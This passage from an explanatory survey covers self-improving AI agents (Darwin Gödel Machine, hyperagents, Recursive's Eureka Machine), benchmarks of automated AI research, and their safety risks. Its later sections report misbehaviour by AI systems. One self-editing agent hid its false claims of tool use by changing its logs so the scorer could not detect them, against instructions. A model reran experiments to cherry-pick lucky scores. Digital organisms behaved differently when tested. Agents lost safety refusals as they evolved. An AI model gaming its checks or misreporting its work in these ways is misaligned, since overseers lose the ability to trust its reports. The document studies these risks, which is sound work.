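where $U$ is expected utility. The right-hand side includes every better rewrite that the search might still find, so a switch that passes the test is the best available choice, at least if the axioms are true. According to the historical overview *2006* (2007), the axioms also cover whatever is known about the environment, and the same test applies even to a rewrite that destroys the proof searcher.

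Almost no interesting change can be proved beneficial. To prove that a new tool would help a language-model agent, the program would need axioms that determine how a network with billions of weights will use the tool on new problems. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) gives the example of a tool for running tests. A machine that requires proof would never adopt this tool because, although it sounds certain to help, a version tuned for one setup may confuse the agent in another.

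The alternative is to make the change and measure the result, as evolution does. That needs a source of changes that are worth testing.

### Language models as a source of mutations

Random edits to a program usually break it, which is why AutoML-Zero had to test trillions of programs. In *Evolution through Large Models* (2022), Lehman, Jain and colleagues instead used a language model trained on code to make the edits. Its training data included records of programmers' changes to existing programs, so its edits resemble those a person might make.

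"Evolution through Large Models" combined a language model that makes changes to programs with MAP-Elites, an algorithm that keeps the best solution it finds of each kind. The search produced hundreds of thousands of working Python programs that build walking robots in a simulated world called Sodarace. The language model's training data had contained no programs of this kind. The evolved programs then became training data for a new model that outputs a walker suited to a given terrain.

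FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system described in *Nature* in 2024, used a language model in a similar way to find new mathematical constructions. Its successor, AlphaEvolve, works on longer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), people supply the instructions, some starting code and an evaluator that scores each program. A language model then proposes edits, and the best correct programs join the pool that later edits start from. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), the evolved program is often a search method instead of a direct answer.

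One AlphaEvolve result improved AI training. Training Google's Gemini models requires multiplying very large matrices, which the chip does in smaller blocks called tiles. The best tile size depends on the hardware, and AlphaEvolve evolved a rule for choosing it. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this rule made the multiplication 23% faster on average than the human experts' rule. The saving on a whole training run is smaller, because multiplication is only part of the work. Gemini models also write AlphaEvolve's edits, so the system slightly speeds up the making of its own successors, although it does not edit its own code.

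### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) edits its own code. Jenny Zhang, who had led the work on OMNI, built it with Clune and others, several of whom have since helped found the company Recursive.

Each agent in the DGM is a Python program wrapped around a language model. The program contains the instructions that the model receives, the tools it can use and the order of its steps. The first agent had only two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing or overwriting whole files. From there, the system repeats a cycle:

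1. Choose a parent from the archive, which at first holds only the original agent.
2. Give another language model, OpenAI's o1, the parent's code and the record of a task that it failed. The model proposes one general improvement and writes it up as a request to a software engineer.
3. Have the parent carry out the request on a copy of its own code. The edited copy is the child.
4. Test the child on 10 programming tasks, then on 50 more if it can still edit code. On the harder benchmark, the strongest agents get another 140.
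5. Add the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored worse than its parent.

The choice of parent balances success against neglect. If an agent solves a proportion $\alpha$ of its tasks and already has $n$ working children, its chance of selection is proportional to

$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha-0.5)}}\times\frac{1}{1+n}$$

Every agent has a weight above zero. An agent that solves 50% of its tasks and has four children gets a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 40% and has no children gets 0.27, so the system is nearly three times as likely to pick the second.

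### Scores, cost and ablations

Zhang and colleagues ran the DGM for 80 iterations on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified consists of real problems reported in open-source Python projects, and Polyglot consists of shorter exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best openly available human-designed agent using the same language model scored 51.0% on the same 200 tasks. On Polyglot, the rate rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. The gap suggests that the top score on the 50 tasks was partly due to luck.

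The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. Testing one agent on 60 tasks from the benchmark cost $350, so most of the money probably went on testing. The run covered only 80 candidates, far fewer than AutoML-Zero searched.

The changes are sensible engineering. The agents learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole, to make several attempts at a task and have a model choose the best, and to consult their earlier attempts. One change makes the agent reject a solution that is empty or alters only the test files, then try again. The model that proposed improvements could see the benchmark's hidden tests, which would have made cheating easy. Zhang and colleagues read the logs and code changes and found no sign of cheating in these runs, although an agent in a separate experiment gamed its score.

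To find out which parts of the system mattered, they removed them one at a time:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot (search tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always picks the best agent as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive made by far the largest difference. It lets the system go back and branch from another agent after a bad edit, which would otherwise damage every later agent. Twice in the ancestry of the best SWE-bench agent, a child scored below its parent but still led to better agents.

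Self-modification mattered less. When the original agent made all the edits, the SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, compared with 30 for the full system, so nearly two thirds of the gain did not depend on the agent getting better at making edits. The other 11 points are the evidence for self-improvement, but that evidence is not very strong, because the full system cost about twice as much to run as this version, and the ten-point difference between them on Polyglot is five tasks out of 50. However, three full runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, averaging 40.7%.

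The agent evolved on SWE-bench also did well with language models it had not evolved with. It solved 59.5% of tasks with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, compared with 19.0% for the original agent, and 33.0% with o3-mini, compared with 23.0%. It also doubled the original agent's score on Polyglot, to 28.9%. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred much less well. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet replaced the o3-mini it had evolved with, it scored 33.3% on Polyglot, compared with 32.0% for the original agent. Many of its changes may have made up for weaknesses of o3-mini.

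### Hyperagents

The DGM depends on its tasks requiring the same skill as editing an agent. Both involve coding, so an agent that gets better at the tasks should also get better at editing agents. Getting better at writing poetry would not give an agent this advantage. o1 also proposes improvements using a fixed prompt that people wrote for coding and that no agent can change.

In *Hyperagents* (March 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues removed that step. A hyperagent is one program with two parts: a task agent that does the task and a meta agent that edits the program, including its own code. The first meta agent was about as simple as possible. It had a prompt to modify any part of the code, and it could look up earlier results and the number of iterations left. The archive works as before.

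On Polyglot this did about as well as the DGM, rising from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. The more informative tests were outside coding. One was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted a paper. Another was to write a reward function for training a simulated four-legged robot. Agents practised on rewards for walking forward, and the final test asked for a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. The scores are medians of five runs on tasks that the search had not used:

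| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.00 | 0.060 |
| DGM | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| DGM with its prompt rewritten by hand for these tasks | 0.59 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.71 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents with the first meta agent fixed | 0.00 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.00 | 0.116 |
| Existing human-made solution | 0.63 | 0.348 |

The rise from 0 to 0.71 overstates the improvement, because the original agent scored zero for putting its answers in the wrong format, and tossing a coin would score about 0.5. The hyperagents' advantage over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, but they clearly worked without hand-adaptation. They also made a real discovery in the robot task. Directly rewarding height produces a robot that stands as tall as it can, while the hyperagents' rewards almost always made it jump.

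### Whether the ability to improve carried over

Zhang and colleagues then tested the meta agents on their own. They took hyperagents from the runs on papers and robots, froze the meta agents, and let each one produce 50 new task agents for an unrelated job, grading solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. The measure is the test score of the best new agent minus that of the starting agent:

| What came from the earlier runs | Median gain after 50 attempts |
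|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| Task agent only | 0.10 |
| Meta agent only | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

Agents from the hand-adapted DGM gained nothing in the same kind of test, so the skill that carried over was in the meta agent. This is the best evidence so far that such a system can get better at making improvements as well as at its tasks.

The evolved meta agents had given themselves tools to keep a history of scores and a memory of what had been tried. In one entry, they noted that the 55th generation was the most accurate at judging papers but too harsh, and that the 64th was better balanced. In another, they noted that a later correction had gone too far, leaving an agent that accepted 94% of papers.

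The starting agents again scored about zero because of their answer format, so part of the gain comes from a meta agent that checks for such faults. The advantage from transfer also seems to fade. When the meta agents could keep changing for 200 iterations, runs starting with a transferred hyperagent reached 0.64 and runs starting from scratch reached 0.61, a difference that could easily be chance. Starting from a good human-made grader, a transferred meta agent raised accuracy on the full grading benchmark from 56.1% to 60.1%.

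### Sharing experience between agents

In the DGM, an agent learns only from its own ancestors, as an animal inherits genes only from its own, but software doesn't need this restriction. *Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades and colleagues, 2026) picks two parents at a time, favouring agents that score well and solve different tasks from the others. Both parents then see each other's past edits, failed attempts and test results before they change their own code.

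This system reached 71.0% on SWE-bench and 88.3% on Polyglot, compared with 56.7% and 68.3% for a version of the DGM given the same models and the same number of new agents. Weng and colleagues switched to a stronger Claude model for the last third of the run, so the rise from the starting score of 20.0% on SWE-bench is not all due to evolution.

In October 2026, Yan, Hou and colleagues went further in *The View from Nowhere* by using the records of every agent tested so far. They had noticed that in one run of Group-Evolving Agents, the population together could solve nine more of the 60 search tasks than its best member. Their method, Population-Centered Evolution, has a language model compare how all the agents handled the same task before the parent is edited. On one task, 10 of 17 agents had submitted nothing, and giving agents more retries had not reliably helped. The comparison showed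 that the cause was that an agent could finish without checking that it had produced a solution.

With the same models and starting agent, Population-Centered Evolution solved 72.1% of 200 SWE-bench tasks and 96.7% of Polyglot tasks, 3.2 and 5.9 points more than Group-Evolving Agents. It also used 36% fewer tokens on SWE-bench and 59% fewer on Polyglot. Each method was run only two or three times per benchmark, but the worst run of Population-Centered Evolution beat the best run of Group-Evolving Agents on the search tasks. Better diagnosis therefore seems to help more than extra candidates.

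### Coding skill and skill at self-improvement

To improve itself, an agent has to find a problem, think of a change and write the code. A coding benchmark mostly tests the ability to write the code. In the DGM, a separate model did most of the work of finding problems and thinking of changes, so the experiment could hardly show whether agents were getting better at either. It does show that agents that were better at coding made more reliable edits. In the full system, 51% of new agents could still edit code, compared with 32.5% when the original agent made every edit.

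The later systems treat skill at coding and skill at improving agents as different. To choose which hyperagents to transfer, Zhang and colleagues looked at how much an agent's descendants had improved on it, giving less weight to distant descendants, rather than at the agent's own score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, another successor, also judges an agent partly by its descendants, according to Yan and colleagues. These methods would be unnecessary if a good coder were always a good improver. The two skills clearly overlap in programming, where hyperagents had no advantage over the DGM, but in other domains an agent can be good at one without being good at the other.

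### What stays fixed

Ren and colleagues divide self-improving agents into those that update the language model's weights and those that change only the scaffold, meaning the program around the model. All the systems in this section change only the scaffold. Scaffold changes are quick to make and easy to undo, but the model limits what they can achieve.

These systems therefore fit Clune's three pillars only loosely. The search redesigns the agent's program, which is an architecture only in a broad sense because the network inside stays the same. The rule that trained the network doesn't change either. A hyperagent's memory and editing procedure belong to the second pillar because they are a learned way of learning, but they work through text and code instead of weights. The third pillar is almost absent because people chose the tasks. One exception is the Red Queen Gödel Machine of July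 2026, in which the evaluators evolve along with the agents. The University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes that work as preliminary.

People also wrote the outer loop, including the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues let hyperagents rewrite that rule, starting from random choice, and in every run the hyperagents soon reinvented a standard formula for balancing exploration against known success. The average test score was 0.49 with the rewritten rules, compared with 0.43 with random choice and 0.53 with the hand-written rule, though the differences were not statistically significant.

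None of these systems has shown accelerating progress. Hyperagents stopped improving within a few hundred iterations, possibly because the tasks never changed. The frozen language model may be a harder limit than the fixed tasks. Zhang and colleagues write that a DGM could in principle rewrite the script that trains its own language model, but they left this for later because of the computation it would take. Testing a new training script requires training a model, which costs more than the few hundred dollars needed to test a new scaffold.

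## Recursive and the automation of AI research

Clune has co-founded a company to test new ways to train whole models, which takes more money than most university laboratories have. Recursive, also known as Recursive Superintelligence, launched in May 2026 with more than $650 million from investors who valued it at $4.65 billion. According to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026), it had fewer than 30 staff at the time. Its chief executive is Richard Socher, formerly chief scientist at Salesforce. Tim Rocktäschel, an AI professor at University College London, is another co-founder.

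### The founding statement

Recursive bases its case on the two arguments Clune made in 2019: the historical trend, in which more computation and data lead "hand-designed methods" to give way to "AI-driven processes", and the precedent of evolution. The company concludes that the fastest path to superintelligence is AI that improves itself through open-ended algorithms. This is a stronger claim than *AI-GAs* made, which was that either path could produce general AI first.

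Recursive has also changed the evolutionary argument and now credits cultural evolution as well as natural selection. Unlike natural selection, which worked without understanding, cultural evolution depends on people who already understand much about the problems they are solving. It is the closer comparison for a system whose agents are language models, but it provides little evidence about how to produce intelligent minds, because it shows what such minds can build on once they exist.

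GV, the company's lead investor, prefers an analogy with flight. Its *Recursive Superintelligence* argues that people who understood aerodynamics could build aircraft that flew much faster than birds, and that people who extract the principles of intelligence will be able to do something similar. Byrnes used the same history to argue against Clune's proposal, because engineers worked out how to fly without repeating nature's search. Recursive's answer is, in effect, to have AI agents do the engineers' job.

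### The Eureka Machine

Recursive calls its research system the Eureka Machine. As Recursive's *Introducing Flint* describes it, the system repeats four steps:

1. Propose an idea, such as a change to how a model trains.
2. Write the code for it.
3. Run an experiment to test it.
4. Use the result to decide what to try next.

The Eureka Machine follows several lines of research at once, builds on earlier experiments and combines promising ideas. Its past results therefore serve much the same purpose as the archive in the Darwin Gödel Machine. Unlike the Darwin Gödel Machine, it also works on training new models.

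In June 2026 Recursive published results on training a language model, the NanoGPT speedrun, and writing GPU kernels, which are small programs that run on a graphics processor. One run started from a plain Transformer and reduced its error from 1.059 to 0.9344 bits per byte. This difference of 0.1246 bits means that the model typically gives each byte of real text a probability $2^{0.1246} \approx 1.09$ times as high as before, and a 100-byte passage a probability about 5,600 times as high.

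The gain is large, but a plain Transformer leaves much room for improvement. Researchers have published many refinements since 2017, and an agent built on a language model can suggest one of them. A run like this is probably a better test of choosing and combining building blocks, Clune's second phase, than of inventing them.

The NanoGPT speedrun has a much stronger starting point. It is a public contest to train a language model with 124 million weights to a fixed level of accuracy as quickly as possible on eight H100 processors. Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, so any new record must improve on two years of work by skilled people. In July, when Recursive signed a $410 million computing agreement with Amazon Web Services, Socher said that Recursive's system could already outperform years of human optimisation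 (Amazon, 2026).

A saving on such a small model may disappear on a large one, though some last. The hand-written optimiser Muon came out of the speedrun, and developers have since used it to train the large models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. Up to March 2026, four of the 77 records credited an AI agent alongside a person, and none of the four introduced an idea as important as Muon. One of these agents did find a bug that people had missed for months, which made the compiled code ignore one of the settings.

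### Flint

Recursive used its next project, a language model called Flint, as a practical test of the Eureka Machine. Flint writes code and runs on a laptop. The company released it in October 2026, with weights that anyone can download.

Flint is a mixture-of-experts model: much of the network is divided into separate parts called experts, and only a few of them process any given piece of text. According to 杨 (2026), in *田渊栋创业后首个模型Flint发布*, Flint has 256 experts, six of which are active at a time, plus one that is always active. It has 40 billion weights in total and uses 2.5 billion for each token. This matters on a laptop, where speed depends heavily on how many weights the chip has to read from memory for each token.

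The Eureka Machine chose those numbers. It started from a design with 35 billion weights, 3 billion of them active, and tried different widths and arrangements of the experts. It settled on the one it projected would give the best combination of speed and coding ability. Compared with the starting design, Flint stores about a seventh more weights but uses a sixth fewer for each token.

After training, the Eureka Machine looked for ways to store the weights in fewer bits. Forty billion weights take up 80 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 20 at 4 bits. Engineers usually keep the output layer, which chooses the next token, at higher precision. The Eureka Machine reduced it to 4 bits as well, because in a model with so few active weights this layer makes up a large share of what the chip has to read. To recover the lost accuracy, it trained the compressed model on that model's own earlier answers,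 with the 16-bit model as the teacher. This took nearly half as many training steps as the standard method, and the compressed model scored within 0.7 points of the original.

The system also wrote kernels for particular chips. On recent Apple laptops, a single kernel now does all the calculations for generating a token, which normally require many separate kernels. Flint produces more than 125 tokens per second on a MacBook Pro with an M4 Pro chip, up to twice as fast as comparable models. It also scores higher on agentic coding benchmarks than any other mixture-of-experts model with fewer than 50 billion weights.

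Recursive credits its Flint coding model to "our small team of people and agents" and writes that its AI system helped to develop nearly every part, including the training data, optimisers and infrastructure. The headline of Constantin (2026), *Recursive Flint is a free laptop coding model built largely by AI*, goes a little further. People decided to build a coding model for laptops and picked the benchmarks it had to do well on. The architecture search then adjusted sizes within a type of network that people had invented. The team took less than four months, which is fast for such a small group, but measuring the system's contribution would require a comparison with a similar team building a similar model without it.

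### Sakana AI

Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, has set up a similar laboratory for recursive self-improvement. It had already worked with Clune's group on the Darwin Gödel Machine and on The AI Scientist, a system that generates a research idea, runs the experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) reports that a paper by The AI Scientist passed the first round of peer review for a workshop at a major conference. The workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so the result shows that the system can produce a complete and passable paper, but it is much weaker evidence that the system can make discoveries other researchers would want to use.

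### Two tests that rank the models differently

The computing company Prime Intellect has run the largest public test of AI agents as researchers. In Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, from August 2026, 18 models made 153 attempts at a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps instead of time. The agents could change the optimiser, the training schedule and the starting weights. They had no access to the internet. The starting recipe needed 3,290 steps, and the best human entry claimed 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726, so it closed

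$$\frac{3290-2726}{3290-2600} \approx 82\%$$

of the gap. Anthropic's Opus 5 closed 54% and the Chinese model Kimi K3 closed 52%, while OpenAI's older GPT-5.5 closed 8%.

Fable 5's best run took 8.7 days on eight H200 processors, which could have performed at most about $6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP in that time. That is roughly 80,000 times less than Grok 4's training used, but it excludes the computation for running Fable 5 itself. The scores are also noisy. Two runs of the same model were typically 54 steps apart after a day, or about 8% of the gap, so small differences between models mean little.

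Almost all the models found similar ideas, and none produced a fundamentally new method. The best ones did better because they experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests, removed changes that no longer helped, and went back to failed ideas once the rest of the recipe had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that each made things worse alone but helped together. Clune expected such interactions between building blocks to be too hard for human designers, but agents that test persistently seem to handle them fairly well on a small model.

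Agents do much better when they can start from other people's work. *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (Prime Intellect, 2026) describes a May experiment in which agents using GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 could consult earlier entries to the contest. Both beat the human baseline of 2,990 steps, and Opus reached 2,930. In August, GPT-5.5 started from a plainer recipe without those entries, and its best result was 3,234 steps. The May experiment also used far more computation, about 14,000 processor-hours for some 10,000 training runs, so access to the entries explains only part of the difference.

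Agents have done worse in other NanoGPT tests. Prime Intellect cites one by the company Intology, in which agents given 2.7 days on eight processors recovered less than 10% of the progress people had made in five months. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gave six agents up to five days and $10,000 each on the version that measures time, and compared their progress with what it had cost people. Percentages from different tests can't be compared directly, because a plain recipe is much easier to improve than one that is already good.

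Epoch AI tried to measure invention more directly. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 processor-hours to find a new way of training a language model after pretraining. They compared the results with SDPO, a recent method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper. On a generous reading, Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, but it slowed training. The figure fell to 15% when Owen and Bye compared scores after equal time and excluded gains from breaking the spirit of the task. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

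| Model | Share of the NanoGPT gap closed | Share of SDPO's gain achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 82% | None |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36% | 15% |

The models rank in a different order on the two tests. This may be partly chance, as Epoch AI used only one research problem, but the tests also reward different kinds of progress. In the speedrun, dozens of small gains add up, and an agent quickly finds out whether each one worked, whereas matching SDPO probably took one good new idea. Prime Intellect also counted only steps, so it did not penalise an optimiser that made each step slower. Epoch AI adjusted for time, which removed much of Sol's apparent gain.

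The checks on results differed too. Both of Epoch AI's models reran nearly identical training runs and benefited from the luckiest ones, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If an agent runs a useless method ten times and reports the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Prime Intellect had prevented this after seeing similar behaviour in earlier runs. To claim a record, an agent had to train its recipe eight times with fixed random seeds, and a program the agent could not alter checked the average.

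Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper during training did better on Epoch AI's test but still fell short of the original result, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the paper. This suggests that agents still have trouble getting known ideas to work, as well as inventing new ones. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating AI research, though they add that progress has been exceptionally fast.

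### Measurements inside the companies

AI companies report much more progress than these tests suggest. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, and people supervised the work. In June, according to The Decoder, Anthropic had said that humans made less than 10% of the decisions about direction. The two figures are consistent only if they measure different things. For example, a person can lead a project in which Claude makes nearly all the small choices about what to try next.

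A share of the work also isn't a measure of speed. If Claude did 26% of the work in no time at all and everything else took as long as before, research would go

$$\frac{1}{1-0.26} \approx 1.35$$

times as fast. METR's own estimate is higher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its finding that Anthropic's models have recently been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of this acceleration, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, report. Counted on a logarithmic scale, that is a speed-up of $2^{0.8}$, or about 1.7 times.

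If both estimates are roughly right, much of the benefit comes from Claude helping with work that people lead. But both are uncertain, and outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential information, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

A controlled experiment avoids some of these problems. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a fine-tuning program run faster, and each was randomly assigned to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the other group achieved in eight, making it 1.8 times as fast. Both groups used AI, so the figure measures the advantage of a newer model over an older one. It also comes from a single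 task with a clear score, the kind on which agents do best.

OpenAI's models also show signs of acceleration. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed how well 13 of them predicted unseen code. The logarithm of their perplexity, a measure of prediction error, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen about seven times as fast, by about 0.156 a year. Better ideas from AI agents could have caused some of this acceleration, but so could larger training runs, better data or better ideas from people.

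The companies' figures can be much better than Epoch AI's and both can still be correct, because the companies' agents work with researchers. The researchers choose the problem, notice when an agent has reported a lucky run, and discard its bad ideas. An agent that fails nine times out of ten can still save them a lot of time if its failures are easy to detect. Epoch AI tested agents without researchers, which is closer to what Recursive ultimately wants to do.

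### Whether this is an AI-generating algorithm

The Eureka Machine covers more of Clune's three pillars than most earlier systems. It searches over architectures, the first pillar, and changes optimisers and training recipes, which belong to the second. It covers the third pillar least. Recursive's system worked on Flint's training data, but people chose the goals, and choosing data for a fixed set of coding benchmarks is much more limited than inventing new kinds of problem, as POET did on a small scale.

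In 2019, Clune expected a simple search to replace the work of inventing and combining building blocks, but the Eureka Machine automates that work. Human knowledge makes this practical. AutoML-Zero had to test trillions of candidate programs, while Prime Intellect's agents needed only about 10,000 training runs to improve on a recipe that experts had already tuned. The agents could test so few candidates because they had learned from decades of human research.

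An AI-GA has to produce general AI, so the term fits Recursive's goal better than its present system. The Eureka Machine is probably best described as a partly automated version of the manual path. It may prove a practical way to build an AI-GA if the agents start choosing the goals themselves and making discoveries that people would not have made.

Recursive would also have to show that the models it builds can improve its research process. It wants every new model to do so, and calls Flint the starting point. But Flint is a small model designed for speed, and the company warns that it may need more guidance than larger models, so it is an unlikely candidate to run the research itself. It would be convincing if a model built by the Eureka Machine ran the next round of experiments and made more progress than its predecessor had on the same budget.

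## Safety and control when the training process is itself learned

When Clune proposed AI-generating algorithms in 2019, he wrote that they are more dangerous than the manual path. His largest worry was a sudden jump. A search might produce little of interest for years, until someone combines the right ingredients with enough computation. A researcher could start an experiment in the evening and find a new intelligence the next morning. Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon and expected warning signs, but he did not rule out a jump without them.

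He also expected designers to have less control over what the resulting AI values, and some ways of speeding up the search could make those values worse. If simulated creatures must compete to survive, as animals do, the search may favour violence and deceit because they help a creature win. A company that thought competition was the quickest route might use it anyway.

An AI-generating algorithm would probably produce a very large network that nobody understands, whereas people who build a machine piece by piece know more about what each piece does. Clune conceded that this difference might not matter much, since ordinary networks are already very hard to understand. His concession looks more important now, because people designed the Transformer and still can't fully explain how a large language model works.

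Clune published anyway, after long discussions with people who thought he should not. He argued that new technology has usually done more good than harm, though this one could be an exception, and that society can prepare better for a danger it knows about. He also found it hard to imagine that nobody would pursue AI-GAs if they are the fastest route to general AI. These are decent reasons for describing the path. Clune also asked more researchers to work on it, which his reasons support less well, because extra work could bring the danger sooner and leave less time to prepare.

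### Goals that nobody chose

In ordinary training, people write the objective. But Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* that training can produce a network with a different objective. This can happen if the network works by search, for example by comparing possible plans and picking the one that scores best on some internal measure. Training selects networks for how well they perform, so the network's objective only has to agree with the one people wrote in the situations that come up during training.

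Their example is an agent that earns a reward for reaching the door in a maze, where all the doors in training are red. Agents that seek doors and agents that seek red things earn the same reward, and their behaviour differs only when the doors are blue and something else is red. The agent that seeks red things then navigates just as skilfully to the wrong place. A few blue doors in training might not fix this. If one maze in a hundred had a blue door, an agent that sought only red things would still collect about 99% of the reward.

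The usual illustration is evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who have their own desires and sometimes decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and they say it is very poorly understood when training produces a network that is itself an optimiser. They also separate meta-learning from their main concern because its optimisers are built on purpose. This distinction does little to lessen the concern about AI-GAs, because a learner that the outer loop was meant to produce could still acquire a goal that merely correlated with success.

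The third pillar adds another difficulty, because a generator that creates a task also defines success in it. In OMNI-EPIC, for example, a language model writes the reward for each new environment as code. Nobody could check millions of rewards by hand, so people would choose only the rule that decides which tasks are worth generating. But a good generator could also help with the maze problem, since worlds that were varied enough would contain doors of every colour. How much it helped would depend on whether the variety happened to cover the differences people care about.

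### Control against creativity

Clune raised these dangers in a few pages of *AI-GAs*, and a year later *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI* (Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman, 2020) examined them more closely. In ordinary training, the score usually directly measures what the designer wants, such as accurate labels for pictures. In open-ended search, the designer instead sets up incentives that might lead to something useful, much as a regulator sets the rules of an economy without choosing its products. This makes the results harder to predict and control.

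Ecoffet and colleagues compare two societies that want to develop a certain technology. One lets scientists study whatever they like and share everything they find. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists work on and what they may tell one another. The free society will probably discover more, but its discoveries may include better biological or nuclear weapons. The controlled society avoids some of these dangers but progresses much more slowly.

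The same trade-off arises in a search because useful results often come from unlikely places. POET's best walker on flat ground, for example, first learned to stand up on a course where it kept tripping over stumps. A rule against courses that make walkers fall would protect a real robot from damage but would also have blocked that improvement.

Ecoffet and colleagues treat the size of this trade-off as an open question and make few firm recommendations. One test they suggest is to give a search algorithm a list of things to discover and a list of things it must never discover, then measure how well it finds the first and avoids the second. Attempts to control living things have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, but cane toads released in Australia devastated wildlife and didn't solve the problem they were brought in for.

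They also question whether learners should always keep to the objective of the search that produced them. Much of what people value, such as justice and art, exists because humans do more than maximise reproduction. This is a fair point about humans, but a learner produced by an AI-GA would be departing from an objective its developers chose. It might adopt better values than they intended, or much worse ones.

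Rules may also stop working as the search continues. *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI* (2025) argues that people would have to keep updating them. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) suggests borrowing methods that keep reinforcement learning agents safe while they explore. Those methods should work best for known dangers. A robot can learn to avoid stairs because people know stairs are dangerous, but it is harder to write a rule about an invention nobody has thought of.

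### High scores without the intended result

Even simple searches often raise a score without doing what their designers wanted. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 accounts of surprises from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. Karl Sims, for example, rewarded creatures for their average speed over ten seconds, hoping they would learn to move along the ground, but they evolved into tall, rigid shapes that fell over. In another case, an evolutionary program meant to repair faulty sorting code made the code return an empty list, which passed the tests because it contained nothing out of order.

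In one reported case, an outer loop was meant to produce networks that learn which foods are poisonous. Food and poison always appeared in turn, so evolution produced networks that ignored what was in front of them and scored very well by alternating between eating and not eating, without learning anything about food.

An experiment with digital organisms shows how a safety test can fail. Charles Ofria wanted to stop the organisms from evolving faster replication, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that replicated faster than its parent. Replication rates still rose, because the organisms evolved not to replicate when they received the inputs used in the test. This required no understanding of the test, which had removed every fast mutant that behaved normally in it.

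The editors chose these stories from 90 submissions, so the collection is good evidence that such things happen, but not of how often they happen. The researchers could usually fix a problem once they noticed it.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* reports a similar, later case with agents that edit their own code. A side experiment tried to stop agents from claiming to have used a tool when they had not, using a scoring program that checked their records for such claims. One agent got a perfect score after only two changes but still made false claims. It had changed how it kept records so that the scoring program could no longer detect them, despite instructions to leave that part alone. The paper reports that this kind of cheating was more common when agents could see the scoring code. Another agent in the same run scored 1.67 out of 2 without cheating, so the search also made real progress, but choosing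 by score alone would have selected the agent that cheated.

### Agents that became less safe as they improved

An agent can also become less safe while it gets better at harmless tasks. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) studied agents that retrain their models, store memories, build tools or rearrange their own workflows. In the memory test, a coding agent worked on ordinary programming problems for three rounds and stored the strategies it found, while its weights stayed fixed. The share of requests for harmful code that it refused fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share that it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Afterwards, it neither refused nor successfully carried out the remaining quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the increase in harm.

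Another agent optimised its workflow for coding scores, and its refusal rate fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The new workflow generated three answers and combined them, which looked harmless but could favour a more detailed answer that was also more harmful. Shao and colleagues also found a decline in models trained by Absolute Zero, even though the problems those models set themselves contained nothing openly harmful.

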